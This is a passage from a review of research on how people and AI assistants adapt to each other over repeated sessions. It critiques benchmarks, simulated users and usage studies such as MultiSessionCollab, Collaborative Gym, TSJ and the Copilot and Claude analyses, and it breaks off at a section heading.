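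Each user keeps the same three preferences from session 1 through session 20, and Mehri and colleagues list changing preferences as future work. They also ran a study with 19 real people, who each completed three sessions with a standard agent and three with an agent that had memory. Between the first and third sessions with the memory agent, the median conversation length fell from 8 turns to 6 in a coding group and from 6 to 4 in a group with mixed tasks. With the standard agent, it rose from 8 to 10 in the coding group and stayed at 8 in the mixed-task group.

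But even these people were acting out preferences adopted for the study, and they made sure the agents followed them throughout. This makes the agents easier to compare, but it rules out one of the main ways the analyst might adapt, which is to start liking the assistant's format.

*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests preferences about the interaction itself, such as how often an agent should ask for confirmation. It defines 31 preference settings and gives each simulated user one, with instructions to show it through their behaviour but never state it. Agents have to record each explanation or request for confirmation as a formal action, as they would a database lookup, so the researchers can compare these actions with the ones that suit the user's preference.

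They ran 283 tasks with each of four models, with and without a sample of earlier interaction that contained hints about the preference. With the sample, the score for how well the agents' behaviour matched the preference rose from 3.28 to 3.88 on a five-point scale, and ratings of the user's experience rose by 7.6%. The agents that had the sample were also told to infer the user's preferences, so the sample may not explain the whole gain. The personalised groups in the study by Akbulut and colleagues had the same problem.

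Each of the four models being tested rated every conversation. The models agreed only moderately with each other, but their average rating was more reliable. On 20 conversations, it correlated fairly well with the ratings of five volunteers (between 0.52 and 0.78, depending on the quality rated). PrefIx tests whether an agent can use a history that somebody else has prepared, which is a useful skill for adaptation. It contains no series of sessions, so it does not show how a person and an agent adapt to each other over time.

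### Real people and a shared workspace

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) introduces a workspace that a person and an agent can both edit. Together they can plan a trip, write the related-work section of a research paper or analyse a table of data. Neither has to wait for a turn, so the person can send three messages in a row or correct a paragraph while the agent is searching for sources. The software notifies the agent when the shared work changes, when a message arrives, or when nothing has happened for a while. The agent then decides whether to act, write to the person or wait.

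In the main study, 99 people worked with an agent based on GPT-4o, producing 50 results for each task. Each person then compared the joint result with one that an autonomous agent had produced from the initial request.

| Task | Joint result preferred | 95% confidence interval | Satisfaction with the collaboration (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86% | 76% to 96% | 3.78 |
| Data analysis | 74% | 62% to 86% | 4.06 |
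| Related work | 66% | 53% to 79% | 3.06 |

These are good results for working together, but they do not establish complementarity, since nobody did the tasks without AI. People may also have favoured a result they helped to make. The autonomous agent had only the initial request, so part of the advantage may come from extra information that a person could have included in that request.

Shao and colleagues also asked 20 professionals per task to use the same agent with and without fixed turns. For both travel planning and data analysis, 70% of comparisons favoured the version without turns. Twenty comparisons per task are too few to be conclusive, but satisfaction in travel planning was also higher without turns, at 3.95 compared with 3.55 (p = 0.012). Removing fixed turns also lets a study of adaptation track changes in when people step in, which it could not do if turns were strict.

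Another of their measures could be useful over many sessions. A language model marks each message that takes the initiative, for example by proposing the next step. If the person sends a share $p$ of these messages, the balance of initiative is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

$H$ is 1 if both take the initiative equally often and 0 if only one of them ever does. It averaged 0.88 in travel-planning tasks and 0.63 in related-work tasks, where people often had to give step-by-step instructions. A long study should also report $p$ itself, because $H$ is the same whichever side leads. If the analyst began by taking 80% of the initiative and ended with 20%, $H$ would be 0.72 both times, although the two would have switched roles.

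In Collaborative Gym, each pair's history lasts one session. The agent keeps notes while it works, but they don't carry over to another session.

#### What people do with the AI's output

A shared workspace makes the person's response visible, but people usually do much of their work in other programs. *Kolab* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) recorded the screens of 50 professionals from 40 occupations. Each worked on problems from their own job, mainly with Claude, in two sessions of about an hour. One architect took a floor plan from the chat and rebuilt it in design software, keeping the zoning but correcting the lobby.

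The researchers labelled 692 human responses to AI output. People used the output unchanged in 66% of cases, modified it in 19% and rejected it in 15%. The benchmark tests how well other models predict these responses and the participants' ratings. GPT-6 scored 51.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.1% at predicting how people would use the output, measured by F1, which penalises both missed and false predictions. Their predictions of people's satisfaction correlated with the real ratings at only 0.38 and 0.08, respectively. For now, a long study can't rely on such models to fill in missing data on how people reacted.

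Two sessions are also too few to tell a trend from ordinary variation. But in the recordings, the rhythm in which people turned to the AI was fairly consistent between sessions (a correlation of 0.59). This suggests that researchers should compare each person with their own earlier behaviour, since differences between people could easily hide a small change.

### People who adapt to an AI that does not

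*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tests whether the person and the AI both change within half an hour. Common ground is the knowledge that two partners share and know that they share. In the task, a helper sees a target pattern of four pieces and tells a worker which of 24 similar-looking pieces to use and where to place them. Each puzzle uses the same four pieces in a new arrangement, so pairs can save effort by agreeing on names for them.

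Forty people worked on a practice puzzle and four more with GPT-4.1, half as the helper and half as the worker. In half the pairs, the helper could see the worker's progress. These pairs solved more puzzles (p < 0.001), but neither group got better from one puzzle to the next.

The messages changed even though the success rate did not. When people were the helper and could see the worker's progress, they used fewer words over the four puzzles (p < 0.01). When GPT-4.1 was the worker, it referred to pieces by the numbers its commands required, and some people adopted this small convention, writing instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". Their use of the numbers appeared to increase when the helper couldn't see the worker's progress, but the trend was not statistically significant.

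GPT-4.1 adapted much less. It kept using long descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" after people had switched to shorter ones. In one pair, the person told it to rotate a striped piece by 90 degrees. In a later puzzle, it placed the same piece without rotating it, and the person had to correct it again.

Shorter messages were not always a good sign either. GPT-4.1 also used fewer words over time when it was the helper and could not see the worker's progress (p < 0.05), but Poelitz and colleagues attribute this to a lack of effort to check understanding. When one person asked, "is that right?", the model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece. A benchmark that treated falling word counts as evidence of growing common ground would have scored this as progress. The findings apply to one model that is no longer current, but word counts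 would have the same flaw as a measure of common ground with a better model.

### Better joint work can come from one side

Suppose the analyst has to correct the assistant three times in the first report and once in the tenth. In MultiSessionCollab, a drop like this would mean that the agent was following preferences better, because the simulated users' preferences can't change. A real analyst might also make fewer corrections because she had given up on a preference that the assistant kept ignoring, or because she had come to like its way of writing. A measure that works with simulated users can therefore fail with people who can adapt.

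Better reports would not show mutual adaptation either. The analyst or the AI alone could have produced the whole improvement, or the analyst's part of it could come from ordinary practice at the task rather than adaptation to the AI.

*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Thirty people each did 20 writing or visual-design tasks with an agent. For ten of them, the agent kept notes on their preferences and how they liked tasks done. For another ten, the researchers retrained the model after each task to prefer the final version over its own first draft. The last ten used an agent that did not adapt.

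People could edit the work directly, comment on it, or change the agent's plan. The software turned their feedback into a list of criteria, which they could correct. To score the agent alone, the researchers took its first draft of each task, before any feedback on that task, and checked it against the final list:

$$\text{solo success} = \frac{\text{criteria that the first draft meets}}{\text{all criteria on the final list}}.$$

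Solo success improved by 4.5% to 12.9% with notes and by 4.5% to 20.9% with retraining. The adapted agents also did better by other users' criteria, gaining up to 8.8% on those that users shared, so part of what they learned was general good practice. By contrast, the handwriting interfaces of Gao and colleagues were useless to anyone but their own writer.

The criteria are a problem because they come from the person, who may be changing too. Suppose the analyst's first draft in week one meets 12 of her 20 criteria, or 60%. By week ten, she has stopped caring about five of the criteria it failed, so a draft no better than the first would meet 12 of 15, or 80%. Comparison with the group whose agent did not adapt would reveal a general decline in standards, but not a decline caused by working with an agent that adapts. Researchers could check for this by having the original agent redo the late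 tasks and scoring its drafts against the late criteria. If it also scored 80%, the improvement would have come from the change in criteria, not the agent. The check would be imperfect because people wrote those criteria while looking at the adapted agent's drafts.

### How the benchmarks compare

In the table, "AI change" means that something the AI learns can affect its later behaviour. "Human change" means that the benchmark lets the person change and measures that change. A removal test measures what the person can do after the AI is taken away.

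| Benchmark | Real people | Repeated pairing | AI change | Human change | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Gym, Shao and colleagues | 99, plus simulated users | No | Within a session | Possible, not measured | No |
| Common-ground benchmark, Poelitz and colleagues | 40 | Five puzzles in one session | Within a session | Measured in their messages | No |
| Kolab, Hayati and colleagues | 50 | Two sessions | Not controlled | Behaviour recorded over two sessions | No |
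| PrefIx, Li and colleagues | No | No, uses a prepared history | Within a session | Preferences fixed | No |
| MultiSessionCollab, Mehri and colleagues | No | 20 sessions | Stored memory | Preferences fixed | No |
| The same, user study | 19 | Three sessions | Stored memory | Preferences assigned | No |
| PAST-Bench, Xue and colleagues | No | 7 to 9 episodes | Stored memory | Scripted | No, removes the AI's memory |
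| *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* | No | 25 sessions | Stored memory | Part of the design | No |
| *VibeMemBench* | No | Past work on the same project | Stored memory | No person involved | No |
| Adaptive agents, Wang and colleagues | 30 | 20 tasks | Stored memory or retraining | Possible, not scored | No |

The benchmarks with the longest interaction histories mostly use scripts or simulated users, which are cheap to run for thousands of sessions but may not represent people well. None of the benchmarks includes a removal test, which would measure how well the person does the task without the assistant, so a pair could score highly even if the person had lost the ability to do the task alone.

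Wang and colleagues may already have data that could fill one of the gaps. Their system logs every message, edit and change of plan, so they could compare how people's instructions changed over time with an agent that adapted and with one that didn't. But with five people per condition in each type of task, only a large difference would show up.

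## Can simulated users stand in for people who change?

A study of ten weekly sessions takes ten weeks, and some participants will drop out. A simulated user can complete the same sessions in an afternoon, and researchers can repeat the run as often as they like. Mehri and colleagues ran 10,000 sessions per agent in MultiSessionCollab, which would be far too expensive with people.

Simulation also helps with the four-cell design, where the real analyst can provide only three of the four scores. Researchers can get all four from a simulated analyst because they can save and restore it. They can also freeze the simulated analyst so that only the assistant adapts, a control condition that no study of real people can include.

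Some studies would also be unethical with real participants, such as giving vulnerable people a chatbot that encourages delusions for two months to see what happens. Mitchell and colleagues count avoiding this problem among the main advantages of simulation. But they point out that most simulators cover only a few sessions, that their scenarios become less realistic over longer periods, and that a simulator can't reveal risks absent from its training data.

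### How a simulated user works

Most simulated users are language models that follow a prompt. For the analyst, the prompt might contain a persona (she is impatient and writes short messages), a goal (a sales report with the totals first) and a memory (a summary of earlier Fridays). At each turn, the model reads the prompt and the conversation so far, then writes her next message or ends the session.

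To simulate adaptation, researchers also need a rule for how the simulated user changes between sessions, such as how much less she checks the totals after each report without mistakes. Many benchmarks leave this out. The simulated user in *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work over many sessions, has no long-term preferences by design. Such a user can test an AI's memory but can't show how people respond to the AI. The Hanabi proxies, which carry nothing over from one game to the next, can't show this either.

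### How close simulated users come within one session

A simulator that misrepresents how people behave in one session is unlikely to get ten sessions right. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of simulators with real people. It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests about flights and online orders from a customer, normally played by a language model. The researchers had 451 people play the customer on 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators working with the same agent.

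Their User-Sim Index (USI) combines six scores, each out of 100:

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\bigl(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\bigr).$$

The first four compare behaviour: communication style, how users give information, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. For each behaviour, the score depends on the simulator's rate $M$ and the human rate $H$:

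$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users, calculated separately for tasks of different difficulty and then averaged. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

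The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. DeepSeek-V3.1 came close to people on reactions to problems (87.6 against 93.5) but fell far short on style (45.1 against 87.4). Simulators tended to be too polite and cooperative, and they volunteered details that a real customer would give only when asked.

These habits make the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. It was lower with four models trained specifically to imitate people, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions. The simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of its human-likeness were higher than people's by 55%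 of the rating scale, so a long study that asked simulated users how satisfied they were could easily get inflated ratings.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues told a simulator to act more like a person, using a persona based on their own findings. In this test of one model on 50 tasks, some behaviours became more realistic, but the USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

#### Errors that cancel out in the average

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also tested τ-bench, using only its shopping tasks. With the same agent, changing the model that played the customer moved the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. An improvement of a few points between two studies could therefore come from a change of simulator.

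The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete tasks from a set of 18, with three tasks at each of six difficulty levels. The levels ranged from tasks where the agent never succeeded with a simulated user to tasks where it always did. The average success rate with simulated users was therefore 50%. With people in the United States it was similar, at 45.2%, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

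Some of that error may be due to chance, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each. A task the agent can complete one time in five will still fail all five runs about a third of the time. But chance in those runs can't explain the differences between groups of people, because they compared every group with the same simulated results.

| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
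|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |

Success rates differed significantly between speakers of the two American dialects (50.6% and 39.4% across all ages), but not between countries. The dialect gap was largest among people over 55. A benchmark that relied on these simulated users would be least accurate for some of the people the agent already served worst.

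Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. People learn to avoid mistakes like leaving out a detail or misreading a request. A simulated user that rarely makes such mistakes in the first session has less room to improve by the tenth, so the simulation would understate how much people's own learning contributes to mutual adaptation.

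### Does training on real conversations help?

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recorded people using a chatbot to answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They then used the conversations about 237 of the questions to train a user simulator based on GPT-4o. The simulator is given a question and writes an opening message to the chatbot. After each reply, it either writes another message or chooses an answer.

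They tested the simulator on 159 other questions by checking how well its accuracy on each question correlated with that of real users. Training raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.63 with GPT-4o as the chatbot, and from 0.39 to 0.65 with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Before training, the simulator greatly overestimated how well people would do because it didn't make their mistakes.

These gains are substantial, but they are smaller when measured against using no simulator at all. Giving each question directly to the chatbot and recording its answer produced correlations of 0.49 and 0.61. The untrained simulator did worse than this, and for Llama-3.1-8b the trained one did only slightly better.

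The trained simulator also cannot change with experience, because it receives one question and the conversation about it, but nothing about the questions the person answered before. It can learn how people typically use a chatbot, but not how someone's ninth conversation differs from their first.

There is also no single correct dataset for training simulated users. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) found that a classifier given only the user's messages could identify which of seven datasets a conversation came from 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Simulators trained on different datasets inherited these differences. When the simulators were used to test AI assistants, the assistants' scores and the gaps between them varied substantially with the simulator's training data.

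#### A high realism score can miss serious faults

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether realism scores fall when a simulator is faulty. The researchers introduced ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work or favouring one agent. The behavioural part of the USI detected none of them, and three other sets of measures detected five or six. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had designed it with these faults in mind.

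Two errors in a simulator can offset each other and go undetected. The original simulator kept conversations going longer than real users did. When the researchers added a fault that made it quit too early, its conversations became closer to the normal length, so its scores for matching real users' behaviour as a group did not fall. A simulator of long-term use could similarly match people's average improvement if it made too few mistakes at the start and learned too slowly.

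Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents cheaply, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds. This is sensible for single sessions. To test adaptation, the smaller set would have to follow the same people through the full series of sessions, because first sessions alone can't confirm a simulator's predictions about the tenth.

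### Thirty simulated days with an AI companion

In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulate long-term use to test how safely AI companions talk to children, teenagers and young adults. Their framework, TSJ ("Theater-Stage-Judge"), covers six language models, 24 kinds of risk and three personas with different levels of psychological vulnerability. Each of the 432 combinations runs for 30 simulated days, giving 12,960 simulated person-days in total.

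Unlike most simulated users, these ones change. Each has a set of psychological variables between 0 and 1, such as separation anxiety. On each simulated day:

1. One language model turns the variables into an inner monologue, without mentioning the numbers.
2. Another model plays the user, guided by the monologue, the day's scene and three relevant memories. The companion also receives the memories. They exchange up to seven turns.
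3. A "director" model reads the conversation and decides how much each variable $s_i$ should change.

The update is

$$s_{t+1,i} = \text{clip}(s_{t,i} + \Delta s_i,\ 0,\ 1), \qquad |\Delta s_i| \le 0.2.$$

If the user's separation anxiety is 0.4 and the director decides that the companion's behaviour should raise it by 0.15, it starts the next day at 0.55. The simulation has the form of a mutual adaptation loop, because what the companion says affects the user's state, which affects what the user says next, and memories of both carry over to later days.

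A separate judge model scores the companion's safety from 0 to 4 each day. Shen and colleagues calculate the share of trials in which the average score so far is at least as high as the score on day one. This share falls until about day 20 of the 30 and hardly changes after that. They conclude that short tests underestimate risk and that estimates become stable only after 140 turns.

#### Why the curve would fall anyway

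The share starts at 100% because on day one the average so far is the day-one score. It would usually fall even if the companion never got less safe. Suppose a companion scores 2 or 4 each day with equal probability, whatever has happened before. Half the trials start with a 2, and their average can never drop below that. The other half start with a 4, and their average drops below it as soon as they score a 2. The share therefore falls from 100% to 75% on day two and 62.5% on day three, and levels off at about 50%.

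The actual shares on day 30 ranged from 37.5% to 55.6% across the six models, averaging 47%. This doesn't prove that nothing got worse, because a different spread of scores would level off at a different share. But the falling curve can't show that safety declined. A simple check would be to shuffle the order of the days within each trial and recalculate the curve. If it looked much the same, the decline would have nothing to do with the length of the relationship.

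The 140-turn figure is also less informative than it seems. It is 20 days multiplied by the maximum of seven turns per day. By day 20, each new day makes up only a twentieth of the average, so the curve would tend to flatten however the user was changing. Shen and colleagues also measured stability by how much further the curve fell by day 30, so they couldn't have detected a decline that began after that.

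Other results from TSJ don't depend on this curve. When simulated teenagers tested the limits of intimacy with the companion, all six models scored lower with the moderately vulnerable persona than with either the more or the less vulnerable one. The paper suggests a useful hypothesis, that obvious distress triggers safeguards that subtler behaviour does not. Researchers can also find specific unsafe replies in the transcripts, even if real teenagers would develop differently.

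Shen and colleagues validated the judge against three experts on 100 episodes and found good agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports the safety scores, but it doesn't show that real users' anxiety or dependence would change as the director specified.

### When the result repeats the rule

Suppose researchers give the simulated analyst a trust level that starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 after each correct report. Her trust level is the probability that she skips checking the totals. After five correct reports, her trust is 0.7, so she checks only 30% of the time. If the researchers concluded from this that reliable assistants make people less careful, they would only be restating their own rule. Had they set the increase to 0.02, she would still be checking 70% of the time.

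A simulation can still reveal consequences of a rule that are not obvious. Suppose two assistants each write ten reports and make one mistake, one assistant in report 2 and the other in report 10. An ordinary accuracy score would be the same for both.

| Rise in trust per correct report | Chance she misses a mistake in report 2 | Chance she misses a mistake in report 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 100% |
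| 0.02 | 22% | 38% |

The later mistake is more dangerous under both rules, so the exact number affects the size of the difference between the assistants but not their ranking. The ranking would reverse if experience made people check more. The simulation therefore supports the claim that late mistakes do more harm if trust grows with correct reports, but it can't show whether people's trust does grow this way.

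The circularity is harder to see when a language model determines how the user changes, as in TSJ. No one has specified how fast dependence grows, so the rate comes from the director model and probably reflects how people are described in its training text. Shen and colleagues point out that their results fit theories of child and adolescent development, but they also used developmental psychology to choose the risks and design the simulated users, so some agreement was to be expected.

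Training can build in the same problem. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) simulates psychotherapy patients. One model generates a network of how a patient's thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect each other, for example anxiety making it hard to concentrate. Another plays the patient. The first model then tries to reconstruct the network from the conversation, and training favours conversations that lead to a closer match. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees rated these patients the most authentic, on average, of the simulators they tried. But a close match shows only that the conversation expresses the network the patient started with, which may not describe any real person accurately.

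*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulated student is valid only if its designers explicitly state what the student knows and how the student learns. Other researchers can at least vary an explicit rule for how a simulated user changes, or compare it with data. They could rerun TSJ with a different director model, a lower limit on daily change or a user whose state never changes. Any finding that persisted with the unchanging user could not be due to the user's adaptation.

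### What an adaptive simulator would have to reproduce

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutoring, argues that researchers should validate any simulator for the behaviour its intended use depends on. A simulator good enough for comparing customer-service agents may be useless for studying adaptation. A simulator used to study adaptation should pass at least five tests against real people.

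Simulated users should start at the same skill level as real users and improve at the same speed. Some real data exist for students. In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026), students needed a median of about seven attempts to reach 80% mastery of a skill. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) compares real and simulated students' estimated knowledge gains after each turn.

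A simulator could match the average curve just by improving a little every session, whatever the AI did. Researchers would therefore need data from people with a frozen AI and people with an adapting one, and the simulator would have to reproduce the difference between the two groups. It should also run freely, continuing from its own earlier behaviour. *UserArena* (2026) tests simulated shoppers first by having them predict a real customer's next action, and then by letting them complete the whole session.

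Simulated users with different personas often behave alike, as both *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) and *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describe. The USI's behavioural scores would not detect this because they compare averages. If every simulated customer were polite in exactly 15.3% of turns, the politeness score would still be perfect.

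Adding random variation to every persona doesn't solve the problem either, because designers can't assume how people vary. In the study of AI practice, students differed greatly in what they knew at the start (the middle half spanned 15.3 percentage points) but hardly at all in how fast they learned (0.26). That pattern may not hold for learning to work with an assistant.

A rule that updates the user after every session tends to change all of the user's behavior, while real people keep many of their habits, such as how often they turn to the AI. Researchers should therefore score a simulator on how well it preserves the habits that real people keep. The closest thing to a simulator validated on repeated sessions is in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), which trained a separate simulator for each of five people who chatted with role-playing characters. Each person contributed about 1,000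 messages over many sessions. The researchers held back complete sessions and asked a judge to tell the person's real messages from the simulator's.

This tests whether the simulator has captured someone's lasting style, but not how they changed. The same kind of data could test both if researchers trained the simulator on early sessions and had it predict later ones.

Every simulated user in TSJ comes back for all 30 days, but real users who dislike an assistant stop using it. If half the users gain 10 points and half lose 10, the average change is zero. If the users who are losing points leave, the remaining users gain 10 on average. A simulator without dropout can't reproduce the second result, which would often occur in a real study. The simulators in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* learn when each person ends a conversation, but giving up on an assistant altogether is a different decision.

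**Responses to an unfamiliar AI.** A simulator is most useful for testing an assistant that nobody has used yet, because there are no recordings to copy. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds a test for this from 89 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. Its simulator infers from a recording what the user wanted and which of the agent's actions they objected to. It then works with two new agents, one told to repeat those actions and one told to avoid them. A faithful simulated user should get better results, with fewer messages, from the second agent.

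With their simulator, the second agent won 66.3% of the comparisons, significantly more than chance. With the three rival simulators, it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, which was not significantly more than chance. One of these rivals followed a script of the user's recorded messages. When the agent did something the script didn't cover, this simulator mostly accepted the work or told the agent to carry on.

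The test checks only whether the simulated user responds in the right direction, because nobody knows what the real programmers would have said to the new agents. Errors also built up quickly. On the original recordings, the simulator's replies scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones when it wrote one reply, but 44.9 when it wrote three in a row.

An experiment with random assignment would be a stricter test, because it shows how similar people respond to different systems. In the image-generation experiment by Jahani and colleagues, for example, researchers could train a simulator only on the DALL-E 2 group, connect it to DALL-E 3 and see whether its prompts lengthened as much as people's did. Testing long-term adaptation would require the same kind of experiment, run over many sessions with an assistant that remembers its users.

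## How do real people change with sustained use?

Anyone building a simulator of adaptive users needs to know how much real users change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), one of the largest studies to follow individual users, found that they changed very little. It tracked 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. It excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so most of these people were probably new to it. The study divided each person's days of use into quarters and compared the first with the last.

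People's messages became 6% to 10% more complex, judging by sentence length, and the share of tasks completed rose by 0% to 2%. Hicke and Tomlinson separately sampled about 1,000 conversations a day to track changes in overall use, and the same measures changed about three times as much in that sample.

The difference came mainly from new users. Suppose 100 people join in April and always write 10-word sentences, and another 100 join in September and always write 14-word sentences. The average rises from 10 words to 12, although nobody has changed. This is a cohort effect, a difference between people who started at different times that looks like change over time. When Hicke and Tomlinson grouped people by when they started, those who started later already behaved in the way the population was shifting toward. The average number of messages per conversation rose across the population, but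 it fell over time among people who used Copilot on 11 to 25 days.

Comparing heavy users with light ones would be even more misleading, because the differences between them were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. People who went on to use Copilot a lot wrote more complex messages from their first conversations.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that use of ChatGPT Enterprise grew both because new firms adopted it and because existing customers used it more. But a firm's use can rise because more of its employees start using the tool, so growth among existing customers does not necessarily mean that any individual changed.

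### How far to trust the Copilot result

The figures for completed tasks are the weakest part of the study. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether each task was complete. To check this kind of judgement, Hicke and Tomlinson each labelled 300 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They agreed on only 62% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Many disagreements were over conversations with no real task, such as a user typing "Hi".

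The check was harder than everyday use because the sample contained as many apparent failures as successes. In a typical mix of WildChat conversations, Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that they would agree with the model 72% and 81% of the time. Still, they treat the measure mainly as a sign of how concrete the task was. A rise of 0% to 2% on such a measure is poor evidence either way about whether people learned to use Copilot better.

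The system is also more than two years old, and people may have more to learn with an assistant that keeps notes about them. The study covers only the person's half of mutual adaptation because it did not measure whether Copilot adapted to its users. Hicke and Tomlinson also acknowledge that averages could hide people who changed in opposite directions.

Comparing quarters would also miss much of the learning if most of it took place in the first few conversations. For someone who used Copilot on 40 days, the first quarter covers ten days, so that learning would be over well before the quarter ended.

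### Habits that form within five sessions

Some evidence of such early learning comes from *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), which analysed the opening messages of about 140,000 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users. The study separated what each person asked for from how they phrased it, for example with "please" or "I need". Among regular users, the number of kinds of request kept growing steadily, while the number of kinds of phrasing soon levelled off. According to the study's fitted curves, the average user had made about four kinds of request in two kinds of phrasing after five sessions, and about 14 kinds of request in three or four kinds of phrasing after 20.

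People's successive messages also became more alike. This trend disappeared when Zhu and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's sessions. Shuffling doesn't change which people are at each point on the curve, so a trend caused by some users leaving would have remained. The simulated AI companions in TSJ needed the same check.

Each user settled on their own way of asking, and users did not become more like each other. An average over all users could therefore show no change while every individual became more set in their habits.

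Zhu and colleagues suggest that people's first few sessions shape their later behavior. People who wrote "please" in any of their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. This difference may instead reflect that some people are simply more polite. The researchers tried to rule this out with a statistical model that gives each user their own baseline, but the model assumes that these baselines are unrelated to early use. A person who is always polite says "please" both early and late, and the model would count that as an effect of the early sessions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such data cannot establish causes.

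Hicke and Tomlinson also warn against treating WildChat users as typical, since they most resemble the heaviest Copilot users. WildChat identifies people only by a coded internet address, which several people may share. Both datasets point to stable habits despite these differences, which is somewhat reassuring.

A change of model may unsettle the habits. Zhu and colleagues studied 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. Their first messages to GPT-4 differed more from their last messages to GPT-3.5 than those last messages differed from each other. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a return to exploring, but people may also have brought different tasks to the new model or switched from one fixed style to another. Either way, when the provider replaces the analyst's model in week eight, researchers should expect her behaviour to shift again and measure it as closely as in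 week one.

### Do experienced users get better results?

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) gives more encouraging figures. It used conversations from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for Anthropic's assistant Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude itself. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow type of task, and about 4 after further adjusting for factors such as country and the version of Claude.

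This suggests that people learn to use Claude better, but it compares different people in the same week rather than tracking the same people over time. Anthropic points out that early adopters may have been more capable from the start, and that people who got poor results may have stopped using it.

Leaving alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, for an average of 70%. Nobody ever improves. If 90% of the first half and 40% of the second are still using the assistant six months later, their average is

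$$\frac{0.45 \times 80 + 0.20 \times 60}{0.45 + 0.20} \approx 73.8.$$

The remaining users appear to have gained almost 4 points from experience. The retention rates are invented, but researchers can't rule them out without data on the people who left.

People seem to differ in how well they work with language models. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional resources. The model helped on average, but the gains depended on how well people could draw out, filter and check its answers. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict the gains. People who were bad at working with the model gained little or did worse, so they would have less reason to keep using one.

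People might also acquire the same skill with use, in which case both explanations would be partly right. Heavy Copilot users already differed from others in their first conversations, so selection probably accounts for a good part of Anthropic's gap. To find out how much, researchers would need to follow the same Claude users from the day they signed up.

A workplace study gives more direct evidence that people learn from using AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Access raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that during outages of the assistant, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than before they had it.

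When a gain is measured against people's own earlier performance, it can't be explained by new people joining. The workers may have learned good answers from the assistant's suggestions, or they may have had more practice at the job. Learning from the suggestions would be a lasting change in response to the AI, though not a skill at using AI. These results don't guarantee that people keep their skills in other settings. Trials that deliberately remove the AI could test this.

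### Do people and models copy each other's language?

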